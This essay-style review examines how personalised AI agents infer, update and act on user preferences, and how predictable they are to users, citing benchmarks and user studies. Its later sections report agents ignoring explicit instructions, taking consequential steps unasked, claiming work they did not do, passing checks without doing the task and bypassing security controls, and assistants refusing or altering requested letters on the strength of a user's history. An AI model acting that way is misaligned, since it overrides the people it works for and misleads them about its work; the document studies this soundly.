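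The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried hard to explain these reversals away. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, they listed thirteen possible objections, designed an experiment to address them, and still found the effect. Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambling. In one study, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering the question. Simon et al. (2008) repeat earlier researchers' comparison of preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them.

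Later work has narrowed this claim. Two groups of economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before deciding, which made reversals less common but did not remove them. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, inferred what each bet was worth to people from repeated choices between the bet and a sum of money. The reversals then largely disappeared, but they came back strongly when the same people stated a value directly.

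People's choices are therefore fairly consistent, and much of the inconsistency is between their choices and the prices they state. An agent that has to pick flights should probably ask the traveller to choose between two real flights rather than name the most she would pay to avoid a change of planes. The bets were also close to equal in value, so a small difference in the question could change the answer, whereas a traveller will prefer to land in the right city however she is asked.

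### Learning from conduct instead

If people's statements are unreliable, an agent could ignore them and infer preferences from people's choices. Economists call these preferences "revealed", as opposed to "stated". Suppose the traveller says that price matters most to her, but she paid extra for a direct flight on seven of her last ten trips. Her agent is now looking for a flight to Lisbon, and it finds one with a change for £110 and a direct one for £165.

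| Profile | Evidence | What the agent books | What happens if the profile is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comes first | Her own statement | One change, £110 | She loses several hours |
| Direct flights are worth paying for | Seven of ten trips | Direct, £165 | She loses £55 |

The two profiles may not really conflict. Let $w$ be the amount she would pay to avoid a change, and $x$ the extra cost of the direct flight on a particular trip. She flies direct when $x \le w$. If the seven direct flights cost up to £60 extra, and the three she turned down would have cost at least £90 extra, then

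$$£60 \le w < £90.$$

She may have said that price matters most because she was thinking of the three trips where it decided her choice. If so, the agent should book the direct flight to Lisbon, since the £55 difference is below £60, but it should book the flight with a change if the difference were £100. An agent that relied only on the count of seven out of ten would have missed this.

The calculation works only if $w$ was the same on every trip and she was free to choose. A client may have paid for five of the direct flights, or she may book with the same airline out of habit and not have looked at the alternatives for years. She may also book late at night when she is tired, and regret the expense in the morning. Limited options can also make her appear to have a preference she doesn't have. If the only direct flights leave early, she may have flown in the morning just to avoid changing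 planes, but her agent has been treating those departures as a liking for mornings.

All these explanations fit the same bookings, so more bookings of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. One sentence from the traveller could, such as "my client was paying". She is more reliable about this than about the subtle influences that Nisbett and Wilson studied, because she can remember who paid. What people say and what they do are therefore useful checks on each other, and an agent has good reason to ask the user about it when the two disagree.

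### Features the user has never considered

Asking users what they want also has a limit, because they can't state a preference about something they don't know exists. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as collecting the ones they already have. Its example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. She couldn't usefully answer a question about it until somebody explained how it affects the ground she can walk on safely.

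Three categories from economics describe what a buyer needs before she can state a preference. For a *search* feature, such as price, she can answer as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, she needs to see examples first. For a *credence* feature, such as type of fabric, she needs an explanation. The same feature can belong to different categories for different people.

The CoShop benchmark tests this with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper represents a real person in an existing dataset, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly. At the start, the shopper is aware of only a few of their own preferences, on average about 4 out of 37 for clothes. The agent then has up to five turns of conversation to ask questions, show examples and explain things. It searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper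 picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

Saracay and colleagues report that no agent exceeded 56%. That figure is GPT-5.2's score for clothes alone, and its average was about half as high:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
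| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |

All five models are older than today's best, so current agents may well do better. Poor searching doesn't explain the low scores, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question about what they wanted, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features.

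The way the agents talked to the shoppers explains much of this. They rarely explained technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something already clear, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, typically used all five turns and had the best average. Its average rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones. The shopper's past ratings or purchases didn't help the two models that were given them, which is another reason to doubt that observing shoppers' behavior can replace talking to them.

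A small study with people supports the basic idea. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, any written preference counted as a success, and the choice blindness experiments show that people readily produce an answer when someone expects one. It would be good to know whether these participants would have given the same answers a week later.

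Saracay and colleagues say that people construct preferences, but each simulated shopper in the CoShop benchmark has a fixed target that the conversation only reveals. The shoppers never change their minds, and the agent can't talk them into wanting a different feature. CoShop can therefore measure whether an agent helps people discover preferences, but not whether it pushes them towards new ones.

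### Conflicting selves

Even a user who understands all the features may want different things at different times. Schrage argues in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* that there is then "no neutral default", so an agent has to take sides. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 description of self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. For example, someone who resolves to diet may still want ice cream at midnight. An agent follows whichever self is giving the instructions, so it can obey perfectly and still work against what the person wanted in a calmer moment.

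One of Schrage's examples is a chief financial officer who tells an agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. At 11 p.m. the same officer tells it to push one through anyway. Schrage wants the agent to record the conflict and show it to the officer, rather than obey at once or refuse. He proposes a charter, written after reflection, under which the agent asks which assumption, success criterion, constraint or trade-off has changed since the officer made the rule.

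Schrage seems right that an agent cannot be neutral when two instructions conflict. If it follows the latest one, it favours the tired officer, and if it enforces the rule, it favours the earlier one. Even a delay makes the late-night decision less likely to go through. But this applies only to conflicts. The traveller wants an aisle seat both in the morning and at midnight, so an agent that books one is not taking sides.

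The case for giving the earlier, calmer self extra protection is less clear. Someone who sets a rule in advance has to predict her circumstances, with less information than she will have later. Suppose the traveller decides in January never to spend more than £150 on a flight. In June, at 11 p.m., she hears that her father is ill and tells the agent to buy a £400 ticket. The June instruction is rushed and emotional, but the agent should obviously follow it. Schrage's charter allows for this, since it lets people reverse earlier decisions and aims only to separate deliberate revision from drift.

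That separation depends on people explaining accurately why they changed their minds, and people often don't know their own reasons. A tired officer who wants to go to bed can probably name an assumption that has changed, even if that isn't the real reason. Schrage recognises that a revision is worthless if it is easy to fake, but he doesn't show that his questions would help detect a fake one. His measurements are also ambiguous. An officer who changes one of seventeen recommendations accepts about 94% of them, which, as Schrage admits, could mean either well-placed trust or inattention.

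Schrage's evidence for separate selves is also thin. His paper is conceptual, with no data or formal model, and he counts a self as real if it can override another. By that standard, new information and an ordinary change of mind would both look like a new self taking over. The preference reversals show that one person can give conflicting answers within an hour or so, but the answers changed because of the form of the question, not a struggle for self-control. Researchers could test the idea by giving some users an agent with a charter and others an agent without one, then asking both groups a month later which decisions they still agreed with. Asking only whether they liked the agent wouldn't be enough, because Schrage predicts that people who let agents bypass their judgement will report rising satisfaction.

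### Can an agent help without steering?

An agent that helps someone form a preference has to choose what to show them, in what order and in what words. The stockings study suggests that order can affect people's choices without their noticing, and the bets study suggests that the form of a question can change the answer. If the agent explains legroom to the traveller but doesn't mention reliability, she will probably care more about legroom. The agent probably can't avoid all such influence, and if it stayed silent, she would be influenced by whatever the booking site displays most prominently.

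But agents can differ in how much they steer a user's preferences, and researchers could measure this. They could give similar users different but equally accurate sets of examples and compare the preferences the users end up with. If people who saw the direct flights first end up valuing them more than people who saw them last, the order influenced their preferences. An agent could reduce such effects by varying the order, including options that go against its current guess, and asking again on another day. It could also record which preferences the user raised herself and which she expressed only after a suggestion, because the second kind deserves less confidence.

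It is harder to say whether AI can improve people's self-knowledge. The sweater study shows that suitable examples and explanations help people give an answer, but participants saw prepared material rather than talking to a working agent. Saracay and colleagues also mention work by Kim and colleagues, who trained agents with a different model of users' preferences and found that real users were more satisfied. Neither result shows that people understood their own wishes better afterwards.

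Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, argues that people may miss some of their own mental processes because they aren't paying attention to them. The title refers to an experiment in which viewers busy with another task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. If Morris is right, people could learn to notice more about how they decide, although he says there is very little direct evidence for this so far.

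An agent could use its records to direct a user's attention in this way. It could show the traveller that on seven trips she has paid up to £60 to avoid a change, and ask whether that fits with her saying that price matters most. She might realise that she values her time more than she thought, or she might point out that the client paid. Either answer would improve the user model, but she would learn something about herself only in the first case.

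## Can users predict what a personalised agent will do?

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether software should learn its users' habits and act for them. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result almost at once and can reverse it. One of his examples, FilmFinder, let people search films with a slider for length and buttons for genre. He wanted users to be able to predict what software would do so that they could take responsibility for the result.

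Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, defended agents that track a user's interests and act while the user does something else. She argued that computers were becoming too complex, and people's tasks too numerous, for users to do everything themselves. She accepted that users would lose some control, but compared this to leaving her car with a mechanic. She didn't know how the mechanic would fix it, and didn't mind as long as the car worked.

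Shneiderman gave a counterexample from the debate itself. Someone had borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph the event, and almost every picture came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers. Anyone who knew this rule could easily have predicted the result, but the borrower didn't know it.

No published study seems to directly measure how well users of personalised agents predict their agents' actions, so it is still unclear how often these users are in the borrower's position. Indirect evidence suggests that many people misunderstand how these systems work, and that feeling able to predict a system is a poor indicator of actually being able to predict it.

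Users can partly predict an agent by ruling out some of the things it might do. Maes described an agent called Kasbah that sold second-hand goods. Its user might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. She couldn't predict the final price, but she could rule out a sale at $5. Similarly, a traveller who sets a spending cap knows what her agent won't pay, but not which flight it will book. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a theoretical paper, makes a similar distinction for an observer who sees only what an agent does. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in a new situation, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. That observer has to reason from what a competent agent would do, whereas the seller and the traveller can rely on limits they set themselves.

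Shneiderman's and Maes's views moved closer during the debate. Shneiderman conceded that software could adapt beneath the surface, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the key and pedal work as before. Maes said that people would still need good interfaces that they operate themselves, and recommended letting users see their user models. But in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, from the same year, Shneiderman argued that even occasional surprises put people off, because they have to stop and work out what happened, and may worry about what will change next. His evidence was mostly anecdotes, such as accounts of pilots switching off their autopilots.

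### Accuracy and predictability in toolbars

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested the disagreement in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008). They showed 23 volunteers pictures of buttons to find and click in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar held eight buttons that the software predicted they would need, and it contained the right one either 50% or 70% of the time. The toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons in the predictable versions and changed at random in the unpredictable ones, to simulate an algorithm too complicated to follow. Every volunteer tried all four combinations of accuracy and predictability, with 60 clicks in each.

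| | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Most recently used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per set of tasks | 197 s | 177 s | 186 s | 188 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| "In control" (1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |
| "Useful" (1 to 7) | 3.55 | 4.77 | 4.07 | 4.25 |
| "Frustrating" (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 2.64 | 3.39 | 3.11 |

Accuracy and predictability both raised overall satisfaction and the feeling of control, but only accuracy made people faster or more likely to use the toolbar. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use. People found the random toolbar at 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one at 50%, and they felt about equally in control of both (4.27 and 4.41). So people can feel fairly in control of software even when they can't predict what it will do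 next, as long as it is usually right.

This supports Maes more than Shneiderman, but it is a limited guide to agents that act on a user's behalf. The volunteers clicked every button themselves, so when the software predicted wrongly, they only had to glance at the toolbar. They were also shown a picture of the right button, whereas a traveller may not know which of two flights she prefers until she has compared them.

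*Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) distinguishes adaptations that users can ignore from those they can't. Copying likely items to a separate place leaves the familiar menu intact, but moving them within the menu can stop people from learning where things are. In one study, a menu that rearranged itself only once made people faster than an ordinary menu did, but in a follow-up, a similar menu that could change after every selection made them slower. An agent that buys a ticket is harder to ignore than either menu, because the purchase has already been made when the user finds out about it.

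Findlater and Gajos also report that highly accurate menus led people to notice fewer of the features they weren't using and to do worse when they later had to do something new. Something similar could happen with agents, because a user whose agent is nearly always right has few chances to learn where it goes wrong.

### When a less accurate agent lets fewer mistakes through

Suppose the traveller takes 100 trips and can choose between two agents. One always books the cheapest direct flight after 10 a.m., which is what she wants on 80 of the trips. She knows the rule, so she can foresee the 20 trips where it will book the wrong flight, such as those with a 9 a.m. meeting, and book them herself. The other agent learns from her behaviour and books the right flight on 92 trips, but she foresees only four of its eight errors.

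If $a$ is the share of trips an agent gets right and $f$ is the share of its errors that she foresees, the share of trips with an uncorrected error is

$$(1-a)(1-f).$$

The rate of mistakes that get through is $0.20 \times 0 = 0$ for the fixed rule and $0.08 \times 0.5 = 0.04$ for the learning agent. The learning agent makes fewer mistakes overall, but it lets through four in every 100 cases.

This assumes that she foresees an error early enough to prevent it, always corrects it successfully, and never interferes with a booking that would have been right. It also ignores how much work each agent leaves her. Let $c$ be the cost of stepping in once and $L$ the cost of an error that gets through. The rule costs her $20c$, and the learning agent costs her $4c + 4L$. The learning agent is therefore better whenever

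$$4c + 4L < 20c, \quad \text{or} \quad L < 4c.$$

If stepping in takes five minutes and an uncorrected error means ten minutes on the phone, the learning agent takes an hour of her time in total and the rule takes 100 minutes. If an uncorrected error costs her a non-refundable fare, the rule is almost certainly better.

She could instead review each of the learning agent's bookings before it pays. If a review takes time $r$ and catches every error, she spends $100r + 8c$ over 100 trips, which is less than $20c$ only if $r$ is below $0.12c$. If a correction takes five minutes, she would have to check each booking in under 36 seconds. The choice blindness experiments suggest that quick checks would miss some errors, especially when the wrong flight resembles the right one.

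The result also reverses if she is worse at applying the rule than I have assumed. If she overlooks more than a fifth of its 20 errors, more than four get through. This could easily happen, because she has to remember the rule each time she plans a trip. But a more accurate learning agent doesn't necessarily help her either. If it improves to 96% accuracy and she can foresee none of the remaining errors, four still get through. This seems quite likely, since developers will probably fix the common, obvious mistakes first.

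### Why personalised agents are hard to foresee

The traveller needs some idea of what is in her agent's user model to predict what the agent will do. Parts of the model may be hidden or change without notice. Even a complete list of stored notes wouldn't be enough, because the wording of her request affects which notes the agent retrieves. "Book a flight to Lisbon" and "Get me to Ngozi's meeting" might refer to the same trip but retrieve different notes, causing the agent to book different flights.

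The same request can also produce different results even when the user model hasn't changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The longer the task, the more likely the result is to vary. If an agent has a 95% chance of taking its usual action at each of ten independent steps, it will take its usual route through the whole task only about 60% of the time. Reducing the randomness helps, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still inconsistent in VitaBench 2.0 when the randomness was set to zero.

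Developers also replace the underlying model from time to time. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) note in *Neural Transparency* that identical instructions can produce different behaviour in different versions of a model. Citing earlier research, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) point out in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* that improving a model can still make users less successful with it by upsetting their expectations. A traveller who has spent six months learning when to check her agent's bookings may have to start again after an update, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall.

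She could cope with some of these difficulties if she knew about them. For example, she could repeat an important instruction in each request in case the agent fails to retrieve it. But she would need a roughly correct idea of how the system works.

### What users think memory does

Many people don't have one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. They found four broad views of how it works:

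- **A temporary store.** Some participants thought that memory lasted only for one conversation.
- **More training data.** Some thought that the company added their conversations to the data that trains the model for everyone.
- **Summaries.** Some thought that the system picks out or summarises important points and stores them separately, which is closest to how memory features usually work.
- **No clear idea.** Some said that they didn't know. One was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

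Users with different views of how an agent's memory works would make different predictions. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation will expect a new chat to start afresh, but a personalised agent may still act on a preference it saved from the old one. Someone who thinks memory is training data may expect deleting a note to have no effect, and so not bother to correct a wrong one.

Experience didn't necessarily help users predict ChatGPT's answers, partly because it gave them little to learn from. One participant complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memories it used for an answer. So if it gives an odd reply, a user can't tell whether an old memory, a new one or something else caused it. Another participant, a combustion researcher, said that old questions about combustion kept affecting answers about unrelated courses.

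Zhang and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view, and 18 people, mostly students in their twenties, would be too few to estimate how common the views are. Some of the views may also have been correct for other chatbots the participants used, some of which kept no memory between conversations. But this also makes prediction harder, because people carry over what they learned from one product to another that works differently.

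### How agents surprise people

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use agents for the first time. The study used two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development. Most people were reasonably successful, although the researchers had deliberately picked simple tasks.

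Participants often didn't know what a prompt would lead to, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling". People hesitated to send a request because they feared setting off a lot of slow or unnecessary work. Some gave the agent only the first step of a task, expecting to add the rest later, but it treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very detailed prompts because they thought they had only one chance to get it right. Some surprises were pleasant. One participant expected to have to supply material for his slides, but the agent did the research itself.

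The agents also made wrong assumptions about users. A participant who asked for a presentation about bats got photographs with very little text, which would have suited an expert but not him. Another, an experienced traveller, got advice for beginners. The agents fitted these users poorly, but they had only just started working for them, so the study can't show whether people predict an agent better after using it for months.

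Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many didn't realise it. Operator often froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. They still gave the agents high usability scores, averaging 69 to 91 out of 100 depending on the task and agent, though novelty may have contributed. Both agents have changed a lot since 2025, so the error rate is probably out of date, but people will misdiagnose a failure in any agent that doesn't report it.

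Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied more experienced users in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used GPT-5.1 to find cases in which an agent departed from what its user expected. GPT-5.1 found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts. In a sample checked by hand, about 95% of its labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the cases.

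The most common complaint, in 15.4% of cases, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In 13.0% the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from an agreed plan, in 7.5% it worked on things outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These last four add up to more than a third of the cases, and they are particularly relevant to prediction because the user had told the agent what to do or could reasonably have expected it to stay within certain limits. In a further 10.3%, the agent reported doing something it hadn't done, so the user couldn't rely on its report to check her prediction.

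The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following them, but the share would also fall if people complained more about other things.

Reddit posts can't show how common each failure is, because people tend to post about striking or costly experiences. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read descriptions of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The results were very different:

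| Type of failure | Share of cases on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Expressing too much certainty | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check without doing the real task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user despite the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
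| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 types of failure, how often people posted about a type was essentially unrelated to how many raters had experienced it. The survey also suggests that people forget much of what their agents do wrong. Before reading the descriptions, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, and only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure. If users forget past failures, they will find it harder to predict the next one.

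Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who only considered it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for, but the difference may also arise because people can report only the failures they noticed. Those who had missed a failure would have said they had never had it.

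Most of these posts concerned coding, where a programmer can inspect every change and usually undo it. Neither the posts nor the survey provides separate evidence on agents fitted to one person. A personalised agent that handles email and travel might surprise people less because it has more information about them, or surprise them more because they can't see that information. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

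### Measuring users' forecasts

Karny and colleagues' study is probably the closest to a direct test. They asked 80 people in the United States to write instructions for a chatbot to provide emotional support. Before talking to it, each person predicted how strongly it would show eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's internal activity as it processed the instructions. On average, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed.

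This suggests that people have trouble predicting even a chatbot they have configured themselves, but it doesn't test whether they can predict its actions. The researchers compared the predictions with scores taken from inside the chatbots, not with what the chatbots went on to do, and the scores were only loosely related to some traits. The participants and the researchers may also have used different scales. The researchers set the top of theirs by generating extreme instructions for each trait, so a participant who predicted "7 out of 10" for empathy could have been right about the chatbot and still been counted as wrong. Half of the participants saw a chart of the scores before chatting. The chart raised their trust in the chatbot, but they didn't revise their instructions any more often than the others.

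*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) compared people's predictions with the output of a system much simpler than an agent. The system labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes with phrases like "wasn't good". Each of the 200 participants saw 20 examples, predicted the labels the system would give to new sentences, and then filled in a questionnaire about how predictable the system felt.

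The questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to how many labels people predicted correctly (a correlation of 0.05). When Schuff and colleagues added randomness to the system, people made more wrong predictions but didn't rate it as less predictable. Changing how the system explained its labels affected how predictable it felt, but not how well people predicted it. However, after adjusting for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the system were moderately better at it. People who trusted the system more were worse at predicting it.

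The toolbar study seems to contradict this, because its volunteers easily noticed which toolbars changed at random. But they tried all four versions within an hour, while each participant in the newer study saw only one. Someone who uses a single personalised agent every day is more like the newer study's participants, because she can't compare it with a more predictable version.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take real situations from users' inboxes and calendars, ask the users what their agents would do in each, and then run the agents several times on copies of the accounts. Counting how many of the agent's mistakes a user predicts, and how often she expects one that doesn't happen, would be more useful than measuring her overall accuracy. If her agent does what she wants 92% of the time, she can be right 92% of the time by always predicting that it will,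 without foreseeing a single error.

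## What happens when the agent's picture of the user is wrong or out of date?

Mismatches have at least four causes, and a correction that works for one may do nothing for another. The traveller's agent could have any of these problems:

| Cause | What the agent has stored | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | She likes early flights | The only direct flights left early, and she wanted to avoid changing planes |
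| Right fact, wrong setting | She wants the cheapest fare | She said this about a holiday, and this trip is for a client who may change the date |
| Changed wishes | She wants to leave before 10 a.m. | She has a new baby |
| Mistaken belief stored as fact | 30 minutes is enough to change planes in Frankfurt | She will probably miss her connection |

Her belief about Frankfurt is an unusual mismatch, because the agent has recorded exactly what she said. But she wants to reach Lisbon, and a booking based on her mistake may not get her there.

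Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example in which Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and wrongly infer that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son. Google also warns that Gemini may connect unrelated topics and struggle with changes such as a divorce. It advises users to tell Gemini about mistakes, for instance by saying "I don't like golf". That should help, but the agent could easily apply the correction too widely, when the father may still want it to book his son's golf lessons.

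### Facts used in the wrong setting

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models bring a memory into a subject where it doesn't belong, which they call cross-domain leakage. For each invented user, they gave 18 models a list of about ten memories, followed by a request on another subject. A model failed if a memory distorted its answer. Using a relevant memory from another subject didn't count as a failure.

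The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The worst combination was memories about education affecting answers about health, at 61%. Leakage was common when the request and a memory shared a phrase, or when a broad theme connected two unrelated subjects. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between users, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. So the problem came mostly from particular combinations of memory and request, not from simply having memories in the prompt.

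These rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find memories and requests that made models fail. They also generated three answers to each request and counted the request as failed if any one of them was bad. If a single answer fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in three is

$$1-(1-q)^3.$$

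This equals 53% when $q$ is about 22%. In practice the same requests tend to fail repeatedly, so the rate for single answers at the median is between 22% and 53%.

The models in this test only wrote answers, but an agent that remembers that the user's partner is vegetarian might order the wrong dinner when the user is eating alone.

### Changed wishes

With Laplace's rule, the traveller's agent favours afternoons only after she has booked nine afternoon flights herself. It could catch up faster by gradually forgetting. Suppose it multiplies all its counts, including the rule's two imaginary trips, by 0.8 before adding each new trip. It starts with 10 for mornings and 2 for afternoons, so after $n$ afternoon flights the counts are

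$$M_n = 10 \times 0.8^n, \qquad A_n = 2 \times 0.8^n + \frac{1-0.8^n}{1-0.8} = 5 - 3 \times 0.8^n.$$

Mornings still lead by 4.10 to 3.77 after four trips, but afternoons lead by 4.02 to 3.28 after five. The lead therefore changes after five trips instead of nine.

The drawback is that chance now affects the estimate more, because in the long run the counts add up to only five trips, however many she has taken. After a long series of morning flights, a single afternoon flight lowers the estimate from nearly 100% to about 80%, and four in a row lower it to 41%. Four afternoon meetings with one client would therefore make the agent switch, even if she still prefers mornings. A factor of 0.9 would take six trips to adapt to the real change but would halve the effect of a single unusual trip, so it may be the better choice here. Whatever the factor, four afternoon flights change the estimate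 by the same amount whether they reflect a new preference or a client's demands.

The calculation also assumes that she makes the bookings. If the agent keeps booking morning flights and counts each one she doesn't challenge as evidence, nine more would raise its estimate to 19/21, or 90%, even though she no longer wants them.

One sentence from her would correct the agent faster than any number of bookings, but people often mention a change without spelling out its consequences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer those consequences. In one example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios, placed the two remarks in long conversation histories, and asked three questions about each. The best existing model they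 tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

The table shows results for Gemini and CUPMem, a memory system the researchers built. A "direct" change, such as signing a lease in another city, concerns the same fact, while a "knock-on" change, such as the broken leg, affects a different fact.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, knock-on |
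|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Since he cycles every day, can you plan his bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it, but it still followed requests that relied on the fact. CUPMem checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold, which helped a lot with such requests. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMem still failed most ordinary requests like the one about the commute, which are closest to what an agent receives. A stronger model with CUPMem might do better, but Chao and colleagues don't report that combination.

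Most existing memory systems didn't solve the problem because they kept the old and new information side by side. One of them, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but even then the model failed 99% of the time. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when users had updated a preference. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered correctly 53% of the time when the memory system Mem0 retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both the old and the new. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose correctly 78% of the time when it had the full conversation.

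Some scenarios in STALE require the model to infer a lot from little evidence. In one, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a desert scorpion in his boot, and the model is expected to conclude that he has moved, though he could also be on holiday. An agent about to send him a parcel would do better to check his address with him than to change it.

### Requests that contradict the history

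An agent can have an accurate record of the past and still act against the user's wishes if it gives that record priority over her latest instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets what it has inferred about a user from their shared history (the relational schema) override a current instruction without the user's permission.

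Yang first collected 118 public reports from Reddit, Xiaohongshu and other sites about assistants that drew on a shared history or interfered with what users wanted. When one user asked for a final image prompt, the assistant listed the user's earlier attempts that day, called the request procrastination and refused. Another assistant refused a technical request, citing an unrelated remark about poor sleep. Sticking to the past can also be what the user wants. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code, and was delighted when it later refused. These reports show that users encounter lock-in, but not how often, because Yang selected them.

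Yang then recreated the conflict with six models. A simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. The executive defended the decision in some runs, wavered in others, and came to regret it in the rest. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the conversation. After defending the decision or wavering, the executive requested an offer to reinstate Alex, and after regretting it, an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. Each model had 15 runs per history, for a total of 270 requests.

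The models delivered 197 of the 270 letters, and 71 of those contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, so the executive got an unaltered letter 47% of the time. Five of the six models also received the same requests without any history, and they delivered all 130 letters.

| Model | Letters delivered | Delivered letters with changes | IPO emails: as asked / different decision / withheld |
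|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the IPO) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

Claude rarely refused outright but usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything. DeepSeek wrote nearly every letter but often added apologies or self-blame. When the executive later invited the models' opinions, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the conversation. GPT-5.5 took a position every time, although it had written every letter, so a model can form a view from a user's history without acting on it.

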